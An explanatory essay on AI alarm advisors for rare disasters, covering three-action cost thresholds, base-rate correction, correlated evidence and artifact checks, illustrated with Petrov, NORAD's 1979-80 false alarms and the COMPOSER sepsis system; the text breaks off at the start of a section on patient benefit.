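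Another option is to monitor for change. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) states that no guarantee is possible for changes absent from the calibration data, so it combines a guaranteed threshold with detectors that make the model more cautious when conditions seem different. Detectors that tracked the model's confidence or the content of its inputs missed changes in how often each answer was correct. A test that tracked how often the model gave each answer over windows of 50 cases caught 95% to 99% of these changes.

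That test would be much weaker for rare disasters. If an event that appears in 1 in 10,000 reports became ten times more common, the alarm rate of the detector from the earlier example would rise only from 1.01% to 1.10%. A window of 50 reports would average about half an alarm in either case.

### Why declining to answer is not enough

Selective prediction removes the answers in which a model has the least confidence, but a model can be highly confident in a dangerous false alarm. The alert Petrov received had the highest reliability rating, so even the strictest threshold on that rating would have let it through.

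The method also makes sense only if declining has minor consequences. *Learning with Rejection* gives typical examples, such as an extra medical test or passing a caller to a human representative. The consequences may be far worse when an advisor says nothing about a possible attack.

People may also misread the silence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 American clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other, the AI withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you". These are the results for the conditions where the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld:

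| | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI declined, clinicians stopped giving the extra unneeded treatments, but they missed as many needed ones as when it misled them. They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not a judgment about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians still took a deferral to mean the condition was absent, or that the predictions still on the screen drew their attention away from the condition.

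The study was an online survey, and the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison. In an exploratory analysis, clinicians who had used such tools before missed treatments at a rate only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for the others, so training might reduce the problem. Still, if people can mistake an explicit deferral for reassurance, an advisor that doesn't mention a possible disaster is at least as likely to reassure them wrongly.

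### Three actions and their costs

An advisor for rare disasters should have three options. It can raise a full alarm, which calls for immediate action, send a flagged alarm to someone who checks it first, or stay silent. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) describe a similar scheme for medicine in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, where they calculate two thresholds for the probability of a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without further testing above the upper one.

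The same method works for alarms. The following costs are purely illustrative, in arbitrary units:

- a false full alarm costs 100
- a missed event costs 10,000
- a check costs 5
- the delay while someone checks a real event costs 500

Assume that checking always settles the matter, and count only costs that the advisor's choice can affect, so that a correct full alarm costs nothing. If the event has probability p, the expected costs are:

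full alarm: 100 × (1 − p)

flagged alarm: 5 + 500 × p

silence: 10,000 × p

A flagged alarm is cheaper than silence when 5 + 500p is less than 10,000p, which means that p is greater than 5/9,500, or about 0.05%. It is cheaper than a full alarm when 5 + 500p is less than 100 − 100p, which means that p is less than 95/600, or about 16%. Between those bounds, flagging is the cheapest action:

| Chance that the event is real | Full alarm | Flagged alarm | Silence | Cheapest |
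|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 5 | 1 | Silence |
| 0.1% | 100 | 5.5 | 10 | Flagged alarm |
| 1% | 99 | 10 | 100 | Flagged alarm |
| 9% | 91 | 50 | 900 | Flagged alarm |
| 50% | 50 | 255 | 5,000 | Full alarm |

The 9% row describes the detector from the first example, where one alarm in eleven is real. Without the option to flag, the advisor would have to raise a full alarm whenever p exceeded 100/10,100, or about 1%, and the average loss per alarm from this detector would be 91 instead of 50.

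The advisor has to compare these bounds with the probability that the event is real, not with the model's stated confidence.

### When checking is slow or impossible

Write F for the cost of a false full alarm, M for a missed event, C for a check and D for the delay. Flagging is then cheapest when p lies between C / (M − D) and (F − C) / (F + D). Changing one assumption at a time moves the bounds as follows:

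| Assumption | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 0.05% | 16% |
| Delay costs 2,000 | 0.06% | 4.5% |
| Delay costs 5,000 | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Check costs 50 | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Check wrongly dismisses one real event in ten | 0.06% | 6.1% |

Slow checking mostly lowers the upper bound, so the advisor should raise more full alarms. Once the loss from delay reaches about 9,500, nearly as much as the loss from missing the event altogether, the two bounds meet at about 1% and flagging for a check never has the lowest expected loss. The advisor must then choose between a full alarm and silence, as it would if checking were impossible. Petrov was close to this position, since ground radar could not have confirmed a real attack in the 8 to 10 minutes he had. A flag may still be worthwhile in such a case because it gives the person deciding a reason to doubt the alarm, but this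 calculation leaves out that benefit.

The people on duty can examine only a limited number of false alarms a day, called the alert budget. When flagged alarms exceed this budget, each check displaces another, so the loss from each check is more than 5. The lower bound should then rise until the flagged alarms fit the budget.

The row for wrong dismissals matters because checks can miss real events. If the check misses one real event in ten, flagging a real event costs 1,450 on average instead of 500, and the upper bound falls from 16% to 6%. A check may also be too weak to be worth doing. According to a book from National Academies Press, a medical test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the threshold for treatment. Rereading the sensor that raised the alarm would often fail this standard, because the same fault would probably give the same reading.

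Checking too little is also a mistake. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the usual two-threshold calculation recommends too little testing because it treats every test result as a plain yes or no. Many tests give a graded result, and the best cutoff for calling it positive depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Similarly, a person who checks an alarm may conclude only that it is "somewhat more likely" to be true, and a calculation that ignores such answers will undervalue the check.

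### Who sets the costs

Geifman and El-Yaniv object to cost-based rules because meaningful costs are often hard to assign, for example to an autopilot disengaging. They prefer to fix a target error rate and maximise coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the reverse, fixing coverage and minimising the error rate. Choosing either target still means deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid a missed event.

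Officials need to estimate only the ratios between the four losses, because multiplying all four by the same number leaves the bounds unchanged. The upper bound doesn't contain M, so officials who disagree about how bad a missed event would be can still agree on when to skip the check. They can also work backwards from a probability threshold to the loss it implies. An official who wants no full alarm below a 50% probability is implicitly setting the loss from a false alarm at 510, slightly more than the loss from delaying a real one.

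The organisation responsible for the decision should probably choose how much weight to give missed events and false alarms, and give a say to the people either error would harm. A developer has reason to give missed events too much weight, because a miss brings more blame than a stream of false alarms that someone else has to check. Late in a shift, the officer on duty is tempted to give missed events too little weight. Setting the weights in writing beforehand protects against both biases and lets others see the value judgements behind the advisor's thresholds.

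### Catastrophic losses

Some losses seem too large for this kind of arithmetic. If a missed attack could kill millions of people, a false alarm looks trivial by comparison, and even a tiny chance of an attack would seem to justify a full alarm.

Increasing only the loss from a missed event justifies more checking. It pushes the lower bound towards zero, so the advisor should almost never stay silent, but the upper bound remains at 16%. Skipping the check on weak evidence is justified only if the delay would also be catastrophic. If the loss is 1,000,000 for a missed event and 50,000 for the delay, the upper bound falls to 0.2%, and the advisor should raise a full alarm on very weak evidence.

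But the harm from a false alarm may grow along with the other harms. Suppose each false alarm makes people one percentage point more likely to ignore the next real event. If missing that event causes 10,000 units of harm, the false alarm causes 100, as in the example. If missing it causes 1,000,000, the false alarm causes 10,000, and the upper bound returns to about 17%.

A false alarm can also cause a catastrophe directly, for instance if a government retaliates against an attack that never happened. Treating the losses from a false alarm and a missed event as both infinite gives no guidance, because a full alarm and silence then have the same infinite expected loss at any probability between 0 and 1. Finite losses can still be compared. If the loss from a false full alarm is 10,000, equal to that from a missed event, and the other losses stay the same, the upper bound rises to 95%.

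This changes the answer for Petrov, who put the odds of an attack at 50-50. Under the original assumptions about harm, that probability calls for a full alarm. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed attack, it calls for a check, if there is time. When the probability of an attack is between 50% and 95%, the advisor should describe the alarm as unconfirmed, because it could not truthfully say that the alarm was probably wrong.

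## Correcting an alarm for the base rate

The thresholds in the previous section apply to the probability that the event is real. A model's output usually isn't that probability, because developers often train detectors on data in which the event is far more common than in real life. To convert the output into that probability, the developer chooses a reference class (the set of similar cases from which to take a base rate), estimates the rate and its uncertainty, corrects the output, and updates the result when new evidence arrives.

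### Choosing a reference class

The reference class has to consist of the same kind of case that the advisor judges. Suppose a disaster happens about once in ten years, or on one day in 3,650. If an advisor reads 1,000 reports a day, and only one of them describes the disaster when it happens, the relevant base rate is the rate per report, about 1 in 3.65 million. At that rate, an alarm from the earlier detector, which has a likelihood ratio of 100, has about a 0.003% chance of being real.

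Most alarms belong to several classes. A cluster of pneumonia cases may also be a winter cluster and a cluster among poultry workers, and the share of clusters that grow into epidemics may differ between these classes. There is no general rule for choosing the right class. A narrow class resembles the present case more closely but contains fewer past cases, so its rate is less certain.

The choice of reference class often makes no practical difference. With the same detector and the illustrative costs used earlier, the advisor should raise a flagged alarm whether the base rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. But if a third class had a rate of 1 in 100, using that rate would justify a full alarm. The developers would then have to choose the class that fits best, or average the rates, giving more weight to the classes that fit better. They should do this before any alarm arrives, because someone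 who picks the class afterwards can usually find one that supports what they already believe.

A feature that defines the reference class cannot also count as evidence. If the base rate comes from clusters among poultry workers, it already accounts for their contact with poultry.

### Estimating the rate of something that has never happened

The obvious estimate of an event's rate, k/n for k occurrences in n cases, fails when the event has never happened. The estimate is then zero, and Bayes' theorem gives a probability of zero however strong the alarm, so an advisor using this estimate would dismiss a real emergency of that kind.

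A common remedy, which *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) applies to coin tosses, is to assume that every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before anyone collected data. The estimate becomes

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After 1,000 days without the event, this gives 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1% a day. Under the same assumption, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between 0.005% and 0.3% a day. The top of this range remains nearly 60 times the bottom however long the record grows without the event. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 100 could therefore have anywhere from a 0.5% to a 23% chance of being real. The average rate is enough for a decision about one alarm, but the range helps in judging whether more research on the base rate could change that decision.

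The formula starts by assuming that a 50% daily chance of a missile attack is as plausible as a 0.1% chance, which is a strange assumption for disasters. This matters most when the record is short. After one year without the event, the formula gives a 33% chance of it happening in the next year if each year counts as one case, but about 50% if each day does.

Breaking the event into stages, some of which have happened, may give a better estimate. If a serious crisis occurs in one year in ten and one crisis in a hundred leads to an attack, the rate is one attack in 1,000 years. The errors multiply too, so if both figures are three times too high, the result is nine times too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar chain of conditional probabilities to estimate how often a model produces harmful outputs that are too rare to find by sampling.

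### Correcting the model's output

A classifier's outputs reflect the mix of cases in its training data. If half of those cases were real events, the outputs assume even odds before any evidence. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) described how to correct for this without retraining the model. In odds, the correction is

corrected odds = model's odds × (deployment prior odds / training prior odds)

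Deployment means real use. The prior odds are the base rate written as odds. When only the base rate changes, researchers call it "prior shift" or "label shift".

Suppose a classifier trained on half positives gives a new case a 95% chance of being a real event, in a setting where 1 case in 1,000 is real. The classifier's odds are 19 to 1, the training odds are 1 to 1, and the deployment odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying the classifier's odds by the ratio of deployment odds to training odds gives corrected odds of 19 to 999, which is a probability of 19/1,018, or about 1.9%.

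The correction also depends on the training mix. The pilot study for *RareAlert* (2026), a screening alarm for rare diseases, used 250 rare-disease cases and 500 others. For a classifier trained on that mix, the training odds would be 1 to 2, and an output of 95% would fall to 3.7% after correction.

For a classifier trained on half positives, the corrected probabilities are:

| Model's output | Base rate 1 in 100 | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 10,000 |
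|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Correction magnifies small errors in a high output. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, if a model outputs 99.9% when it should output 99%, the corrected probability is 50% instead of 9%. The outputs therefore have to be well calibrated on the training mix before they are corrected. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) points out that the outputs of modern neural networks are not well calibrated. It finds that the 2002 method works very well if developers recalibrate the model first.

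The correction should also be applied only once. If the model's output already accounts for the real base rate, a second correction divides the odds by another 999 and hides real emergencies.

General-purpose language models are harder to correct, because nobody knows what base rate is built into their answers. *MoBayes* (2026) reports that a language model diagnosing patients by itself did much worse on rare diseases than on common ones, and attributes the gap to the greater number of medical texts about common diseases. For disasters the bias could go the other way, since people write more about attacks and epidemics than about uneventful days. The MoBayes system uses a separate program to calculate the probabilities from tables of symptoms and diseases, and its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the disease was. An alarm system could similarly take only the likelihood ratio from the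 language model and apply the base rate in ordinary code.

### When the signal itself has changed

The correction assumes that only the frequency of real events has changed since training, and that both events and non-events still produce the same signals as before. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes this kind of change from covariate shift, in which different kinds of input become common but the probability of the event given any particular input stays the same.

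In September 1983, reflected sunlight probably violated this assumption for cases with no attack. The correction would have accounted for the rarity of attacks but not for the glare.

One warning sign is a change in how often the alarm goes off. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 1.1% of reports should set off the earlier detector. If 3% do, either the event has become about 20 times more common or ordinary reports have changed. Either change could produce the same alarm rate, so someone has to investigate a sample of the alarms.

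A change in what real events look like is harder to notice because there are few or none to examine. Developers can periodically test the detector on realistic cases, but these tests reveal only the changes that someone thought to include.

### When the base rate jumps

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives a disease outbreak as an example of a sudden change in the base rate. If the rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the 95% output in the earlier example should be corrected to 50% instead of 1.9%. An advisor that keeps using the old rate will flag most of its alarms as implausible when many of them are real.

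The 2002 method can also estimate the new rate from cases whose true status is unknown. It starts with a guess, corrects every output using that guess, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as its next guess, and repeats until the estimate stabilizes. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) tracks a changing rate as new cases arrive.

These methods are risky for rare disasters. If the earlier detector's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, a method that still assumed 1% would double its estimate of the event's frequency, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. A sensor fault that caused many false alarms could lead the advisor to infer that a crisis had begun, and so to rate those same alarms as more likely to be true.

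The evidence for a higher base rate should therefore come from somewhere else, such as laboratory tests in an outbreak, and it need not be conclusive. If there is a 20% chance that the outbreak has begun, the average base rate is 20% of 1 in 20 plus 80% of 1 in 1,000, or about 1.1%. Correcting the 95% output with this base rate gives 17%.

A military crisis may raise the false-alarm rate as well as the base rate of attack. Troop movements and exercises that would be unusual in peacetime become common, whether or not anyone plans to attack. Raising the base rate without lowering the likelihood ratio of these signals would exaggerate the danger.

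### Repeated alerts from one source

The last step, updating on new evidence, can go wrong when several reports come from one source. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for measurements with normally distributed errors. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then k reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Five reports are worth five if ρ is 0, about 1.7 if it is 0.5, and 1.1 if it is 0.9. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million reports are worth less than two.

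A possible fault limits the evidence in a similar way. If a satellite fault produces a stream of launch reports on one night in 1,000, the likelihood ratio for the whole stream cannot exceed 1,000, however many reports it contains.

Shao and colleagues also worked out exact values for yes-or-no reports. In their puzzles, each report is right 65% of the time, and each source gives three reports. When all three agree, their combined value depends on the correlation between a source's errors:

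| Correlation within the source | Worth in independent reports | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

People often instruct language models to count each source only once. This is correct in the last row, where the reports are copies, but it discards real evidence in the other rows. Shao's team gave four models the exact reliability and correlation of the reports and compared their answers with and without the instruction. When the reports were independent, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 followed it in all 744 puzzles, and their average squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to being wrong by about 21 percentage points. Nearly all of that error comes from the rule, so both models must have been almost exactly right without it.

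The rule helped the weaker models in some conditions. GPT-6 Luna followed it closely in only 165 of the 744 puzzles, but its answers improved slightly. Claude Haiku 5.5 got worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. For an advisor built on a strong model, stating how the reports depend on each other therefore seems better than imposing a blanket rule. If nobody knows how they depend on each other, counting a source once protects against false alarms but may underrate a real emergency.

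Agreement between AI systems can mislead in the same way. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than you would expect from three messages. It also finds that models adopt a source's error more often when the error matches an answer they were already likely to give.

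### How well language models use a rate they are given

In 2024, researchers found that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as much as people do, according to *CogBias* (2026). Newer models do much better when the question states the numbers.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports an experiment from October and November 2026. Each of 20 invented scenarios gave a test's accuracy and a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30%, and the model had to estimate how likely a positive result was to be correct. For a test that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the right answers are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%. Jhang then regressed the model's answers on the base rates, with both in log odds. A slope of 1 is correct, and a slope of 0 means the model ignored the base rate.

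The slope was 1.00 for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their answers were also nearly exact, which a slope of 1 doesn't guarantee, since a model could have that slope and still overstate the odds tenfold every time. However, the lowest base rate was 1%, which is far higher than the rate of most disasters.

Results were worse when Jhang put the numbers into a short story and turned off the models' reasoning. Average errors for a single estimate ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemma 4 26B to 26 for Qwen3-8B, while gpt-oss-120b, which still used reasoning, was off by 0.1. When answering on a scale of 0 to 100, Qwen3-8B repeated one of the percentages from the story in 14 of 32 cases. The stories may not be the only cause, since there were just eight and many questions used odd scales, such as 0 to 7. In a later experiment with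 four models, asking for step-by-step arithmetic cut the average error from 5.1 points to 0.8.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo et al., 2026) tested models on a harder task, in which they also had to judge how reliable a source was. A model knew the contents of two urns and the chance that each was in use. It saw one coloured chip from the chosen urn, and another participant reported the colour of a second. These reports were true 80% of the time, but the model had to estimate that figure itself. Of the ten configurations tested, all from the GPT-5.6 and Claude families, every one except Claude Haiku 4.5 combined the prior and the evidence almost perfectly.

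The models were much worse at estimating the participant's reliability. Haiku 4.5 treated the participant's report as worthless in 73% of sessions, and GPT-5.6 Terra usually either trusted it completely or ignored it. Irrelevant details also mattered. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna ignored 46% of reports from people described as Black but only 9% from people described as white. Luna ignored at least twice as many reports after a warning that they were not always accurate, but it should only have trusted each one slightly less. An advisor that received a similar warning about its sensors might dismiss a real emergency.

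Feedback helped Luna estimate the participant's reliability. When it learned after each round whether the report had been true, its estimate rose from 51% to 76% over twelve rounds. Its updates followed the same (k + 1)/(n + 2) formula. A disaster advisor can learn about its sensors this way from false alarms, but it will rarely get feedback on real events.

### Two kinds of base-rate neglect

Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, argues that base-rate neglect can be either of two mistakes. One is to ignore how common the outcome is, and the other is to ignore how common the cue is. For an alarm, the outcome is the event and the cue is the signal. Shavit writes the judged strength of the connection as

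J = γ × [log s + ρ₁ × log P(outcome) − ρ₂ × log P(cue)]

where s is the chance of the cue when the outcome occurs and γ sets the overall scale. A weight ρ of 1 corrects fully for that base rate, and a weight of 0 ignores it.

Suppose an event followed one signal 18 out of 24 times and another signal 6 out of 8 times. Both signals are right 75% of the time, but someone who counts only the successes will think the first is three times as good. An advisor could likewise put too much trust in a sensor that goes off often.

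Shavit also proves that some tests cannot detect this second mistake. If a tester asks whether a given alarm is real or false, the signal's frequency affects both answers equally and cancels out. To detect the mistake, the tester would have to ask for a rating or compare signals that occur at different rates.

The theory is about human learners, and its main prediction, that the two weights can vary separately, is still untested. The models in Jhang's first test evidently made neither mistake, since their probabilities were nearly exact. But they were given the rates, and an advisor that has to learn them from a log of past alarms might do worse.

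### Looking for a rate that nobody has supplied

An advisor may use a stated base rate perfectly and still not think to look for one when none is given. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) had small language models forecast the answers to 500 real yes-or-no questions, 15% of which resolved yes. The models' average forecasts ranged from 33% to 49%. Forecasting 15% for every question would have given a lower squared error than any of the models achieved.

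The models did have useful information. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, they assigned the higher probability to the one that happened 71% to 75% of the time. But their forecasts were too high overall, and reading news articles made this worse. Qwen2.5-7B's average forecast fell from 49% to 39% in a setup with a prompt that stressed base rates. That setup also gave the model fewer articles, so the prompt may not account for the whole drop. These models are small and old, and current ones may do better.

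*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) and *AlphaBet* (2026) prompt their forecasting agents to find the base rate for the relevant reference class before considering the details, so that a vivid story doesn't dominate the forecast. The agent still has to choose a sensible class. An alarm advisor should therefore report which class it used, how many cases the class contains and how many were real, so that the person on duty can check the choice.

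## Checking for artifacts and implausible scenarios

A base rate gives an advisor the same reason to doubt every alarm of a given kind. The advisor can do better by checking whether the input behind a particular alarm looks faulty or unfamiliar, and whether the real event would produce a signal like this one. Both checks help the advisor judge whether the event or an artifact better explains the signal.

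### The artifact as a rival explanation

The earlier calculations used a single number, P(A | not E), for all the ways an alarm can be false. Treating the artifact as a hypothesis of its own, with its own prior probability and likelihood, lets the advisor use whatever people know about the system's faults:

P(attack | signal) / P(artifact | signal) = [P(attack) / P(artifact)] × [P(signal | attack) / P(signal | artifact)]

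In a hypothetical warning system, the chance of a missile attack on any night is 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a fault that makes the system report launches is 1 in 1,000. If the system reports launches, the odds of an attack against an artifact are 1 to 100 before considering the report's details. If the report shows five missiles, and an attack would look like that 1% of the time and an artifact 30% of the time, the pattern is 30 times as likely under an artifact, and the odds of an attack fall to 1 to 3,000.

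The alarm is still evidence of an attack. On a night with no attack and no fault, the screen shows nothing, so seeing five missiles on it raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000. An advisor should be able to report both that an attack is about 33 times more likely than usual and that the alarm is almost certainly false.

Splitting the calculation also makes disagreements easier to locate. The prior for an artifact depends on the machine, and engineers can estimate it from fault records. If the system is so new that it fails one night in 100, the odds are 1 to 30,000, but if it fails one night in 100,000, they are 1 to 30. The likelihood of a five-missile attack depends on the enemy's plans, which engineers have no special knowledge of.

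The pattern helps much less when an artifact resembles the disaster. Suppose the screen shows hundreds of missiles, as it would in 80% of attacks but only 1% of artifacts. The odds of an attack against an artifact are 80 to 100, which gives a 44% chance of an attack. But if one artifact in ten is a stray exercise that looks just like an attack, artifacts produce this pattern about 9% of the time, and the chance of an attack drops to about 8%. The training tape of November 1979 was an artifact of this kind. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, people had some doubts about that warning from the beginning because tensions between the United States and the Soviet Union were low, which is a base-rate argument.

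### What an independent sensor adds

Suppose a ground radar detects 95% of attacks once the missiles have risen into its view, and reports missiles by mistake on one night in 10,000. If it confirms the five missiles, the likelihood ratio is 9,500, which raises the odds of an attack from 1:3,000 to about 3:1, a probability of 76%. If it detects nothing by the time missiles should be in view, the odds fall to about 1:60,000.

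But if 1% of the faults that affect the satellite system also affect the radar's display, perhaps because both send data through the same computer, the likelihood ratio of a confirmation drops from 9,500 to about 94, and the chance of an attack drops from 76% to 3%.

American missile warning checks two kinds of sensor against each other, which the military calls dual phenomenology. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* that satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while radars track the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud could produce the heat signal but not the radar track. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, Hayes (2026) finds the same principle in a 2011 American instruction, which also lists solar glare and the aurora among the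 things that sensors can mistake for a launch.

Hart and Goldwater also give a rare count of how often such a system has to deal with false signals. Officers held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America, and 69 in the first half of 1980. Four alarms in that period reached the next level, which brought in more senior officials:

| Date | Cause |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | A radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile |
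| November 1979 | Simulated data entered the warning computer |
| March 1980 | The Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to follow a threatening path |
| June 1980 | A computer chip failed |

The March alarm came from real missiles, so an advisor's list of rival explanations has to include harmless events as well as faults. Military spokesmen told the senators that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. That is about one day in 150, or seven times the artifact rate in the example. The estimate was only an impression, because nobody had kept records before June 1980. To avoid relying on such impressions, an advisor needs a log of past artifacts, just as it needs one of past disasters.

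### How officers recognised the false alarm of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines and, according to Forden, Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. But NORAD, the warning centre that had supposedly sent the information, had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and then a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched ones.

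Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change in any order that a real attack would produce, and command posts that should have received the same information were seeing different data.

The failed chip was in equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. NORAD tested the lines by constantly sending a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers could not see the error. Afterwards, NORAD changed the format of the test message and added such a display. From then on, under most conditions, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to compare NORAD's message with data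 directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

Software could make all three observations. Comparing a processed message with its source is probably the easiest to automate, because it doesn't require predicting what an enemy might do.

### When the evidence agrees too well

A possible artifact can also make additional evidence less convincing. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a Roman pot that is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. However, 1% of pots come from makers who added the element to their clay, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they come from.

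The first few positive results raise the probability that the pot is British, which peaks at about 95% after five. A normal British pot would rarely test positive many times in a row, so further positive results increasingly suggest that the pot was altered, in which case the test provides no evidence of its origin. After 20 positive results in a row, the probability that the pot is British is down to 62%, and with more it approaches 50%.

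The same thing happens when witnesses pick a suspect from a police line-up. Gunn and colleagues use experimental results in which witnesses missed a guilty person 48% of the time, and estimate that witnesses would pick a given innocent suspect about 13% of the time. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is so biased that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. The researchers connect this to an ancient Jewish rule under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges had condemned him.

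This supports Petrov's feeling that an alert which had passed 28 or 29 checks was too good. Suppose a real launch passes each of 28 checks 90% of the time, because clouds or an odd angle sometimes spoil the signal, while a steady bright reflection passes each one 99% of the time. The reflection is then about 14 times as likely to get a perfect score. But the argument depends on how often real launches fail a check, and there may be no data on that for a new system. If real launches almost always pass, a perfect score gives no reason for doubt.

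### How COMPOSER sets aside unfamiliar cases

Few systems that watch for disasters publish their results, but hospitals have tested similar checks in systems that predict sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. The University of California San Diego developed COMPOSER, which reads patients' records every hour and predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors would suspect it. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how COMPOSER avoids judging out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike its training data. These may come from an unusual patient, a typing error or missing blood tests.

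COMPOSER uses conformal prediction, which measures how unusual a new case is compared with a set of stored cases. It stores two sets of hourly records, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. The developers selected these records by how much data was missing and how far off the model's predictions had been. For both criteria, they chose the limits that worked best when they gave extra weight to catching sepsis.

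For each new record, a neural network first condenses 40 clinical variables and their recent trends into a shorter list of numbers. COMPOSER compares this list with every case in a stored set. The less it resembles them overall, the more unusual it is. The system then calculates

p = (stored cases at least as unusual as the new one) / (all stored cases in the set)

If a set holds 1,000 cases and 30 of them are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 0.03. COMPOSER calculates p for both sets. If p is above 0.05 for either one, it estimates the risk of sepsis. Otherwise it marks the record "indeterminate" and gives no prediction.

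The 5% threshold limits how often the test rejects a case that comes from the same population as a stored set, but not how often it accepts a faulty input. A fault that produces ordinary-looking data will pass. In practice, COMPOSER set aside 14% to 25% of records, depending on the patient group, probably because the stored cases were a selected group with better data than usual.

The study covered 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments. About 93,000 of them supplied the training data, and the other 423,000 belonged to six test groups:

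| Test group | Patients | Share with sepsis | Positive predictive value | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, intensive care | 3,406 | 22.5% | 38.0% | 0.031 |
| Hospital A, intensive care, later period | 3,596 | 20.4% | 35.5% | 0.029 |
| Hospital B, intensive care | 45,812 | 17.3% | 24.3% | 0.043 |
| Hospital A, emergency | 19,807 | 8.2% | 20.1% | 0.042 |
| Hospital A, emergency, later period | 19,945 | 9.0% | 20.8% | 0.047 |
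| Hospital B, emergency | 330,299 | 4.4% | 13.4% | 0.038 |

At these rates, a unit with 20 beds would have 14 to 23 false alarms a day. A simpler neural network had 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour in Hospital B's intensive care units, compared with COMPOSER's 0.043. But the simpler network also lacked other parts of COMPOSER, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to setting cases aside. The simpler network's reported positive predictive value of 23.0% is also hard to reconcile with its false alarm rate, because together the two figures would mean more correct alarms than hours with sepsis.

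A system could reduce false alarms by setting aside the patients who most need attention. The sepsis-alert system COMPOSER mostly avoided this, marking roughly 20% of non-septic hours as indeterminate but only 8% of septic ones. In the median group, however, it marked every septic hour as indeterminate for 1.1% of septic patients, who therefore could never have triggered a timely alarm.

By these figures, an indeterminate result is only weak evidence against sepsis, with a likelihood ratio of 8% divided by 20%, or 0.4. If 3% of hours are septic, about 1.2% of indeterminate hours are septic. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that the system could, for example, recommend another blood test.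 That would be closer to a plausibility flag, because staff would still learn that the score was high. As built, COMPOSER withholds the prediction, and clinicians may take its absence as reassurance.

### Whether patients benefited

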